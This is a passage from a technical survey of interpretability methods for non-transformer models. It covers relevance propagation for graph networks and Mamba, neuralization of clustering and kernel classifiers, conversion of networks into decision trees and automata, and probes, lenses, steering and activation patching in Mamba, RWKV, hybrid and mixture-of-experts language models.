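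They also removed tokens one at a time and compared the change in BERT's output with the relevance scores. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, the reverse of the ranking on Llama 2. On longer reviews, it was about 0.25 for both. But when they removed tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP (0.83 against 0.79), so the ranking depends partly on the test. Removing one token at a time also doesn't show how to divide credit among tokens. If three numbers have a product of 24, for example, setting any one of them to zero lowers the product by 24, so the three effects add up to 72 rather than 24.

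A set of rules for every layer can still be incomplete. In 2025, *Revisiting LRP* pointed out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers had ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the sequence. These versions lost the relevance that belonged to a token's position, which violated conservation.

### Paths through a graph

In a graph neural network, information can reach the output by many routes. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which assigns relevance to whole routes, called *walks*. A walk lists the node the information is at in each layer, and it may stay at a node or return to one.

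Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with the values 1, 2 and 0. At each of two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. The first layer produces 3, 3 and 2, and after the second layer B holds 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Seven walks end at B:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → A → B | 1 |
| A → B → B | 1 |
| B → A → B | 2 |
| B → B → B | 2 |
| B → C → B | 2 |
| C → B → B | 0 |
| C → C → B | 0 |

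Scores for single nodes would be 2 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, which would not show that a quarter of the output passed through C. In a molecule, the walks can show which combinations of linked atoms mattered.

GNN-LRP scores a walk by applying LRP repeatedly, at each step keeping only the relevance that passes through the next node on the walk. The calculation depends on how the graph network combines messages, so *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* gives separate rules for three popular types of graph network.

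The number of possible walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 100 nodes and four layers, there are up to 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes a 2022 method that sums the relevance of all walks within a chosen part of the graph without listing them, because walks that share a stretch also share that part of the calculation. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the sums with maxima to find the most relevant walks in polynomial time. The search is exact for paths through individual units and approximate for paths through whole nodes. It also works on other feed-forward networks.

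### Mamba

Mamba has no attention layers, but its calculations can be rewritten in a similar form. At step t, a state-space layer updates its state hₜ and produces an output yₜ:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ how much of the current input enters, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly shows that an earlier input xₛ affects yₜ with the weight

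Cₜ · Aₜ · Aₜ₋₁ · … · Aₛ₊₁ · Bₛ

In 2024 Ali, Zimerman and Wolf proposed treating these weights as a hidden form of attention. This made it possible to apply attention rollout, and a gradient-weighted version called MambaAttr, to Mamba. Both methods have the same weaknesses as attention maps, since the weights describe only one part of each layer.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) instead adapted relevance propagation in *MambaLRP*. They started with gradient times input and used algebra to find three components where relevance failed to add up.

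- **The SiLU activation function.** It computes y = x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18, because σ(x) also changes with x. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the input receives exactly 1.76.
- **The state-space layer.** Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ all depend on the input, so gradient times input also counts the input's effect on them. MambaLRP treats them as constants. If the old state is 4, the input is 1, A = 0.5 and B = 1, the new state is 2 + 1 = 3. Two thirds of its relevance go to the old state and one third to the input.
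- **The gate.** Mamba multiplies the state-space layer's output by a gate that also depends on the input, which doubles the relevance, as in the LSTM. MambaLRP gives half to each factor.

These rules take little code. A programmer marks certain quantities as constants, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and then computes gradient times input as usual. For the gate, marking half the product as constant halves both slopes. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, each factor then receives 1, for a total of 2. Arras, Puri and colleagues proved that the same approach reproduces AttnLRP.

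Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the explanations by removing parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and again measured the area between the two curves. The table gives the results for Mamba-2.8B on film reviews and short medical biographies, and for Vision Mamba on photographs.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
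| Random scores | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP with only the transformer's normalisation rule | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP also came first on two other text datasets and on two smaller language models. It took 0.43 seconds per explanation on the smallest model, compared with 22.8 seconds for integrated gradients. Its score on photographs is slightly inflated, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same test to decide which of Vision Mamba's layers should have the γ-rule. But that choice raised the score only from 4.684 to 4.715, far too little to account for the lead.

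They then left out one new rule at a time. Without the rule for the state-space layer, the score for photographs fell from 4.715 to 0.144. It fell to 4.022 without the rule for the gate and to 4.618 without the rule for SiLU. An analyst who applied the transformer rules to Mamba would still get a heatmap, but it would be considerably less faithful.

The best rule for a gate differed from the one for LSTMs. Giving all the relevance to the state-space output and none to the gate, as signal-take-all does, lowered the score for photographs to 3.592. MambaLRP does, however, give no relevance to Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ, even though they control what the model retains. It could therefore miss a token that matters only because it makes the model keep or discard something else, much as signal-take-all missed the moneybag.

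In one use of MambaLRP, a Mamba model had to find a passkey in a long text full of irrelevant sentences. The model gave the correct answer, 6300, but MambaLRP traced the last digits to the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300" instead of the one that stated the passkey. An accuracy score would have counted this as a success. A simple way to confirm where the digits came from would be to change the room number and run the model again.

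### One rule per operation

New architectures mostly recombine familiar operations such as addition, multiplication and softmax, so *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives rules for 47 basic operations instead of for whole layers. Existing software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of each model it supports, whereas the paper's program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that machine-learning software already keeps to compute gradients.

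That record is missing some values that LRP requires. The software doesn't store the terms of a sum, because the slope with respect to each term is 1 whatever its value, but LRP needs the terms to divide the relevance among them. When DynamicLRP reaches an addition, it postpones dividing the relevance, continues back through the record until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then does so.

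DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama, the speech model Whisper and Mamba. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were in Mamba, all of one type that Lee and Millan Arias consider easy to add. But they reported faithfulness tests for only two language transformers, an image transformer and VGG-16, not for Mamba. On the image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP with a score of 1.46. On VGG-16 it scored 1.77, against 1.69 for an established LRP program.

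Having a rule for every operation also doesn't guarantee that the rules suit the model. Mamba multiplies numbers in both its state-space layer and its gate, and MambaLRP treats the two differently. A single rule for multiplication can't do that without information about what each product is for. Lee and Millan Arias themselves adjusted their settings for the image transformer, skipping the softmax and sending relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer.

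LRP has spread to new tasks. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series, averaging the size of each input's relevance over many cases to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on it. It could reuse the existing rules because the architecture was a transformer. LRP can also explain kernel machines and clustering models, but only after they are rewritten as neural networks.

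## Translating one kind of model into another to explain it

*Neuralization* rewrites a clustering method or kernel machine as a neural network, algebraically and without retraining, so that it has the layers relevance propagation needs. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues did this for k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.

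Suppose the centres are (4,0) and (0,0), and the point is (3,1). Its squared distance is 2 from the first centre and 10 from the other, so it joins the cluster at (4,0) by a margin of 8. For any point (x₁, x₂), the margin is

(x₁² + x₂²) − ((x₁ − 4)² + x₂²) = 8x₁ − 16

The squares cancel and leave a linear function, which a single unit of a neural network can compute. At x₁ = 3 it gives 8, as before. The second input has zero weight, so it doesn't affect the result, although it accounts for half of the point's squared distance from (4,0). Someone who looked only at that distance could easily think the second input mattered.

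With more centres, the network has one linear unit per competing cluster and takes the minimum of their outputs. A third centre at (4,6) adds the unit 36 − 12x₂, which gives 24 at (3,1). The minimum is still 8, so (0,0) is still the closest competitor. The second input matters against (4,6), which an analyst can see by propagating relevance through that unit alone. If the model assigns points to clusters by probability, a smooth version of the minimum gives exactly the log-odds of membership. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) points out that each network explains only one cluster, so ten clusters need ten networks.

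An exact translation still leaves a choice about how to divide the score. If x₁ is measured from zero, it contributes 24 and the constant contributes −16, for a total of 8. If x₁ is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, it contributes all 8.

Kernel k-means, which can find clusters with curved boundaries, produces a much larger network. It has a linear unit for every pair of examples from the cluster and a competitor, so two clusters of 1,000 examples each need a million units. In a test on handwritten digits, Kauffmann and colleagues limited the number of units by using ten representative points per digit. They fixed the clusters to match the digits, and kernel k-means then recognised more than 90% of the digits, compared with 63% for standard k-means. For a "3", the explanations highlighted two gaps on the left that would turn it into an "8" if filled in.

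In a pixel-flipping test, neuralization did better than two gradient methods but worse than integrated gradients and a method that fits a local linear model. The latter two are slower, and they had an advantage because the test replaced pixels with values from the same reference image they used.

Kauffmann and colleagues also clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%, but the explanations suggested that the clusters still made sense. For example, two messages from different newsgroups shared a cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". This is a good reason not to reject a clustering for low purity alone, but a few examples can't show that most of the clusters were sensible.

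### Anomaly detectors and classifiers

A one-class support vector machine learns from normal examples and scores a new case by its total similarity to some of them. An anomaly's score is hard to explain because the scoring function is almost flat far from the data. With one stored example and the similarity exp(−d²/2), a case at distance d = 10 scores about 10⁻²² and one at distance 20 about 10⁻⁸⁷. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) takes the negative logarithm of the score, which turns these values into 50 and 200. This keeps the ranking of cases and turns the model into a two-layer network that computes distances and then takes their smooth minimum.

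Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon tested their method on double images with a familiar digit on the left and nothing on the right. When they put unfamiliar digits on both sides, the method assigned relevance to both, whereas a simple statistical model largely ignored the left one. In another test, the detector was trained on online comments without personal attacks. It then flagged a sarcastic insult, and the most relevant word was "fantastic". They caution that the model hadn't detected the irony, since the word was simply rare in neutral comments.

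Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extended neuralization to ordinary support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Here the translation preserves every decision but not the score. Let S₊ and S₋ be a case's weighted total similarity to the stored examples of each class. Leaving out a constant term, the original score is S₊ − S₋, while the network's score works out to

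(1/γ) · log(S₊ / S₋)

where γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Both are positive exactly when S₊ is larger. But if the totals are 0.02 and 0.01 for one case and 0.0002 and 0.0001 for another, the original score falls by a factor of 100 and the network's doesn't change. The explanation is therefore about how the totals compare, not about the number that the original model outputs.

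A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k closest training examples. Its output jumps from one class to the other, so it has no useful gradient. Suppose k = 3 and the squared distances are 1, 4 and 9 to the nearest positive examples and 2 and 6 to the nearest negative ones. The three closest examples are at 1, 2 and 4, so the positive class wins by two votes to one. The equivalent neural network compares the second-closest example of each class, which gives 6 − 4 = 2. This number is positive whenever the positive class wins, and it changes smoothly enough for explanation methods to use.

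Bley and colleagues compared methods with a version of pixel-flipping that records how soon the classification changes. The table shows results for nearest-neighbour classifiers on five of their 11 datasets. Scores range from −1 to 1, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Occlusion | SHAP | Relevance propagation after neuralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia images | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Breast images | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
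| Wine quality | 0.457 | 0.426 | 0.393 |
| Car evaluation | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| Rice varieties | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 |

Neuralization ranked first on nine of the 11 datasets. For support vector machines, it ranked first or second on eight. It needs only about as much computation as two predictions. However, Bley and colleagues ran SHAP with just ten random orders of feature removal, and using more might have narrowed the gap on images.

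On every dataset, gradient times input worked better on the support vector machines after they were translated into neural networks than before, although both versions make the same decisions. So a model's form can affect how well an explanation method works even when the model's decisions don't change.

Neuralization also applies to methods that don't make predictions. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) uses it on a measure of how far apart two datasets are, to find which inputs account for the difference.

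### Networks as decision trees

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, translates in the opposite direction, from network to tree. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and passes its total input along unchanged when it is on. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function. A decision tree can therefore test the units one by one and store the resulting linear function in each leaf.

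The six-weight network translates into a very small tree. If x₁ > x₂, only the first unit is on and the output is x₁ − x₂. Otherwise the output is x₂ − x₁. The tree needs only two leaves, rather than the four that two units could produce, because the units are never both on and either formula gives the right output when both are off.

In general, n units can produce up to 2ⁿ leaves. A first layer of 64 units alone could produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Pruning helps in small cases, and Aytekin used it to cut a tree from 16 leaves to 5 for a network that had learned y = x². Classifiers allow further savings, because only the highest score matters. In an example from *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), a network gives three actions scores of 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). Conversion produces tests at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.001, but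 the first action scores highest up to 0.001 and the third scores highest above it, so only the second test is needed.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of the growth by building only the branches that training examples reach. Networks with 12 hidden units became trees with 39 to 398 nodes. A network with 96 hidden units, whose full tree could in theory have about 8 × 10²⁸ leaves, became a tree with 7,638,684 nodes. The trees match the networks' outputs to machine precision, but they need a new leaf whenever an input activates a combination of hidden units that the training examples did not.

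The tests in these trees are also harder to read than those in an ordinary decision tree. An ordinary test might check whether someone is over 40, while these check whether a weighted sum of all the inputs exceeds some value. Monke and colleagues consider the trees potentially too complex to understand and summarise each prediction by multiplying every input by its weight in the leaf. They call the result the ground truth for feature importance. In a ReLU network, the weights in the leaf are the gradient, so this result is gradient times input. It correctly describes the linear function in the leaf but not what would happen if an input were missing. Monke and colleagues concede that importance has several meanings and that their comparison may favour one of them.

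They also ran LIME and SHAP on each network and its equivalent tree. On most of the classification datasets, the scores for the two versions differed widely, with relative errors as high as 277%. Both methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, which were practically identical for the two versions, so the gap probably comes from random sampling or some detail of the set-up rather than from the form of the model.

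The conversion also works for convolutional networks and simple recurrent ones, though for recurrent networks the depth of the tree is multiplied by the number of time steps. It is exact only if the network is made of linear pieces. Smooth activation functions would need infinitely many branches, so a tree can only approximate them. Transformers' attention layers also multiply activations together, which rules out an exact tree of this kind.

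Decision trees can also be translated into networks. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that every decision tree is equivalent to a restricted kind of three-layer network, and that every network of that kind is equivalent to a decision tree. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) uses an exact encoding of this sort to train trees with methods developed for networks. A network can be far more compact than a tree because different branches share its units. According to Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks*, M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 units can represent about a million leaves.

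### Automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. To check whether a string has an even number of 1s, for example, it needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A recurrent network also updates a state at every step, but its state is a vector of real numbers, so it may never repeat a state exactly, and there may be no finite automaton that matches it on all inputs.

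Early extraction methods divided the range of each hidden value into intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a state. With two intervals per value, 8 hidden values give 256 combinations, but 100 hidden values give about 10³⁰. Other methods grouped the network's states with k-means. In both cases, researchers had to choose how finely to divide the states before they knew what the network was doing.

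Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a learning algorithm called L*, which relies on two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, which they could answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, which is probably intractable to answer exactly, so they compared the proposal with a second, rough automaton built from the network's states. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. Either the proposal was wrong and the string became a counterexample for L*, or the rough automaton had wrongly merged two states, which they then separated with a support vector machine.

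Every counterexample is a real error in the proposed automaton, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. Some extractions grow to more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size and keep the last automaton proposed. The method still showed that some networks with 100% accuracy on their training and test data had not learned the intended rule, by producing strings that they misclassified.

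### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Engineers often distil a large network into a smaller one to save computation, but that doesn't make the network readable. When the goal is explanation, the new model is usually a small decision tree or a linear model. Samek and colleagues distinguish such global surrogates from local ones like LIME.

An exact translation preserves the function, however large the resulting model, while distillation fixes the new model's size at the risk of errors. If a ten-leaf tree agrees with a network on 95% of 10,000 cases, its explanation is certainly wrong for the other 500. It may also be wrong for many of the rest, since two models can use different inputs to reach the same output, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Aytekin also complains that distilling networks into trees performs poorly.

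*Editable XAI* (2026) distils a network into a decision tree, and can also translate a tree that a user has written into a network with the same structure. The translation preserves the user's rules, but this does not show how much of the original network the distillation preserved.

### Whether a translation makes a model less opaque

Aytekin concludes from the equivalence with decision trees that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box view of them is obsolete. This follows only if every decision tree is interpretable, and the tree with 7,638,684 nodes is not. A single case may go through 96 tests, each using a weighted sum of all the inputs, before reaching a leaf. Søgaard draws the safer conclusion that people should judge networks and trees in the same way.

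A translation can still help if it leads someone to a shorter description. The tree for the six-weight network makes it obvious that the network computes a distance. Nobody has found a comparable summary in the tree for the 96-unit network, which only spreads the same computation over millions of nodes.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a reputation for being easy to explain. Their rule takes one sentence to state, and a doctor can look at the seven training images that decided a pneumonia diagnosis. But those images don't show which parts of the new image made it resemble them. Bley and colleagues identified those parts more accurately by turning the classifier into a neural network.

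## Probes, lenses and steering outside the standard transformer

Neuralization rewrites a model so that an explanation method can run on it, whereas probes, lenses and steering vectors work directly on the activations of the existing model. Researchers developed most of these tools on transformers that generate one token at a time, but the formulas don't involve attention, so the tools should also run on many other networks.

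### What each tool needs

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes an activation vector h from inside a network and computes

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b so that the score is high for, say, true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth that a weighted sum can extract. The network may not use that information. A probe needs only activation vectors of a fixed length, which almost any neural network has.

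One simple choice for w is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. If those averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0). A new statement with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 5. This is higher than 4, the score of the midpoint between the averages, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

*Steering* uses the same subtraction to change what a model does:

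v = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

new h = h + m · v

The multiplier m sets the strength of the push, and a negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour. In the example, adding v once to the "false" average of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the "true" average. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes the experiments that introduced the term "steering vector", in which researchers looked for vectors that would make a transformer produce a chosen sentence. They had earlier done this with LSTMs, so the idea didn't depend on attention even at the start.

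The *logit lens* shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A language model normally turns its final residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by normalising the vector and multiplying it by a matrix, W. Seen from layer ℓ, the output is

norm(hₗ + everything the later layers add) · W

and the logit lens simply leaves out the later layers:

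norm(hₗ) · W

Suppose the first number in the stream is the logit for "Paris" and the second is the logit for "Rome", and ignore the normalisation. If the stream is (1, 2) halfway through, the lens gives Rome a probability of 73%. If the later layers then add (3, 0), the final stream is (4, 2) and the model gives Paris 88%.

Intermediate layers may not represent tokens in the same way as the last one. The *tuned lens* therefore trains a correction for each layer, replacing hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ so that the prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite the top token, and information they rely on may never appear as a top token.

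Both lenses need a residual stream, and each block should normalise its own input rather than the running total. Mamba meets these conditions. The original 2017 transformer doesn't, because it normalised the running total after every addition, and it is unclear whether the lenses suit that design.

### Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried probes, lenses and steering on Mamba, but only lenses and steering on RWKV. Both are modern recurrent language models. The AAAI conference published the work as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025).

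The steering experiments compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and RWKV with Llama 2 at about 7 billion parameters. The prompts were multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. One asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. Each question came in two versions, one ending with the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two versions' activations at the answer letter.

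Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 for Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 for BTLM (hallucination). It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so the typical effect was smaller. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, since stronger steering didn't always have a stronger effect on Llama 2.

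The results for ordinary steering don't support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because they compress the past into a small state. But steering the state itself also changed the behaviour of both recurrent models, using a vector computed by the same subtraction on the recurrent state instead of the residual stream. Using both vectors together worked slightly better than using one, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

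Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds less. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of two changes to the same state would still add up in a purely linear model. The effect of steering must also level off, either inside the model or in the conversion to probabilities.

State steering needs only one intervention because the recurrence carries the change forward, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. In one demonstration, the vector came from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". Adding half of this vector to RWKV's state just before the response produced a story in French. The published stories are selected examples and don't show how often this works.

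The tuned lens worked on three sizes of Mamba and on an earlier version of RWKV. Paulo and colleagues measured its predictions by *perplexity*, which is 10 if a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. As in transformers, perplexity fell steadily with depth, and at every layer it was lower for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Mamba's early layers had much higher perplexity under the logit lens than the other models' early layers did. This is because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so the lens mostly recovers the input token early in the network. Transformers can share a matrix this way too, so recurrence doesn't cause the difference.

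Paulo and colleagues tested the probes on a harder task. They trained eleven versions of each model, on different subjects, to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. A probe that guessed would have an AUROC of 0.5.

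| Way of training the probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM in the third row, but its results for the eleven subjects average 0.71, so Mamba's lead is modest throughout. BTLM did slightly better than Mamba in a related test that used the probes' outputs to detect whether Bob's name had changed the model's behaviour.

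Probe scores varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On sentiment, the probes averaged 0.92 for both models. On squaring numbers, they averaged 0.50 for Mamba and 0.51 for BTLM, although both models' own answers to Alice's hard squaring questions scored above 0.75. The models evidently had some information that the probes missed. This failure has little to do with recurrence, since it also occurred in the transformer.

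### Patching and editing facts in Mamba

Probes and lenses read activations without showing what the activations do. *Activation patching* tests this by copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball". They replaced Jordan with Pelé, ran the model again, and restored one activation from the Jordan run. The *indirect effect* of that activation is

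(p after patching − p with Pelé) / (p with Jordan − p with Pelé)

where p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after patching, the activation has restored half of the difference and its indirect effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream had large effects in two places: at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. In the late layers, this restores most of the finished calculation. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models.

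The components responsible match less closely. In transformers, attention outputs matter mainly at the late site and MLP outputs mainly at the early site. Mamba's state-space outputs also matter mainly at the late site, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component with a strong effect only at the early site. Someone who knows where a transformer recalls a fact can therefore guess roughly where Mamba does, but not which component is responsible.

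They also edited facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix. The matrix W turns an input vector k, which represents the subject, into an output vector. To make the output v instead, the simplest change is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

which has no effect on inputs at right angles to k. ROME also tries to protect other facts. If it changes the model's answer about Emmanuel Macron from president of France to president of England, for example, Joe Biden should remain president of the United States. A successful edit also has to survive rewording of the prompt.

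In transformers, ROME changes a fact by editing a matrix in an MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tested edits to each of the three large matrices in its blocks, using 2,000 facts. Edits to all three worked over a range of early and middle layers, although in early layers, edits to the matrix that feeds the state-space path generalized poorly to reworded prompts. Edits to the gate and output matrices became less successful after about layer 43. Since editing any of the three matrices can change the same fact, a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

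Blocking the flow of information between two tokens is harder in Mamba than in a transformer. In a transformer, an analyst can block the flow from token 3 to token 900 by setting one attention weight to zero in each head. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens in a short convolution before they enter the state, so the input at token 3 also contains information from nearby tokens.

### Amplifying a suspected bottleneck

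Steering can also multiply activations instead of adding a vector to them. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used this method to improve Mamba's general performance rather than change a particular behaviour.

They began with the smallest Mamba, which has 24 layers, and measured how each layer's computation was spread over pieces of its parameters. The measure peaked at layer 20, which they interpreted as a bottleneck. They then identified the activation subspaces in that layer that varied most between inputs and removed them one at a time. They multiplied a subspace by 5 if removing it lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 if removing it made little difference.

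This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual benchmarks. The smallest Mamba improved from 84% to 92% on a test of finding one fact in a long text.

The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker than the evidence that amplification can help. Sunku Mohan and colleagues selected 668 of 768 subspaces and amplified 590 of them, which is most of the layer rather than a narrow channel. They also compared steering at different layers on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Steering layer 20 gave an accuracy of 72.5%, the same as no steering, while steering the other layers lowered it. This suggests only that layer 20 tolerates amplification, and it is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% gain they report on IFEval elsewhere. A redesigned Mamba trained from scratch also did better on long texts, but they didn't test its seven changes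 separately.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine recurrence with attention. Most of their layers use *linear attention*, which here means any method that compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, as Mamba does. A few use ordinary *softmax attention*, which can look up earlier tokens directly. Earlier researchers had mostly credited the softmax layers with finding information in the prompt.

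Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, examined this in the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 model lines. They prompted the models with a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

They first stopped the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn and converted the output at that point into a prediction, which is essentially the logit lens. Accuracy stayed at chance until layer 19, a softmax layer, and then rose abruptly. From this result alone, an analyst might conclude that the linear layers before layer 19 contribute little.

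Zeng and colleagues used patching to test what the linear layers contribute. They ran two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". They then copied the output of the three linear layers just before layer 19 from the banana run into the ginger run, at the last token only. In 99% of such cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. Copying from any other group of linear layers had no effect.

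Softmax attention compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, so the linear layers could have influenced either. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the query and the keys, one at a time, without the three linear layers. Layer 19 favoured the correct entry in only about half of the prompts when the query was computed without them, but in every prompt when the keys were. So the linear layers build the query, and softmax attention does the lookup. Copying only the three layers' recurrent state, before the last token arrived, also redirected 99% of the answers.

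Two common shortcuts, removing a component to see whether accuracy falls and patching one layer at a time, would not have revealed this. Removing the three layers cut layer 19's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers recovered the answer. Patching any single layer in Qwen3.5-9B redirected no answers, while patching one layer in the smallest Granite model redirected 93%.

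The first linear layers serve a different function. Removing them cut accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a simple linear transformation of each token restored it to 100%. The transformation didn't replace everything they do, since the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7.

In larger models, several groups of linear layers build queries for different softmax layers. Zeng and colleagues had to patch these groups simultaneously to redirect 98% of answers in Qwen3.5-27B and 75% in Qwen3.5-35B, a mixture-of-experts model. They also replaced the query-building layers of a Granite model with those of Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to connect them. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed the Granite layers without replacing them.

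All these results concern looking up a single word in a short, artificial dictionary. Answering a question about a long document may also require the model to work out what to look for, and the division of labour could differ there.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Barez and colleagues warn that in mixture-of-experts models, a patch in one layer can change which experts run later, which affects how to interpret any measured effect. Suppose a patch raises the logit of the correct answer by 2, but by only 0.5 when the later layers are forced to use the same experts as before. The other 1.5 came from the change of experts. Both measurements are correct, but the first is the total effect of the patch and the second is its effect with the later experts held fixed.

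*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) measures the total effect of replacing an active expert with an inactive one at up to three chosen layers. The other layers choose their experts normally, and any changes in their choices count as part of the effect. This helps predict what the model will do after an intervention, but is less helpful for working out what the replaced expert itself contributed.

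Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tried to isolate that contribution. They gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit for "Virginia" exceeded that for a wrong answer, "Milan". Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduced the difference. They then restored the output of a whole layer of experts from the run without noise, and later restored only one expert's contribution.

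An expert's contribution was the layer's output minus the layer's output with that expert switched off. Switching an expert off didn't bring in a replacement or increase the weights of the remaining experts. This keeps the routing within the layer fixed, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the model could route to another expert.

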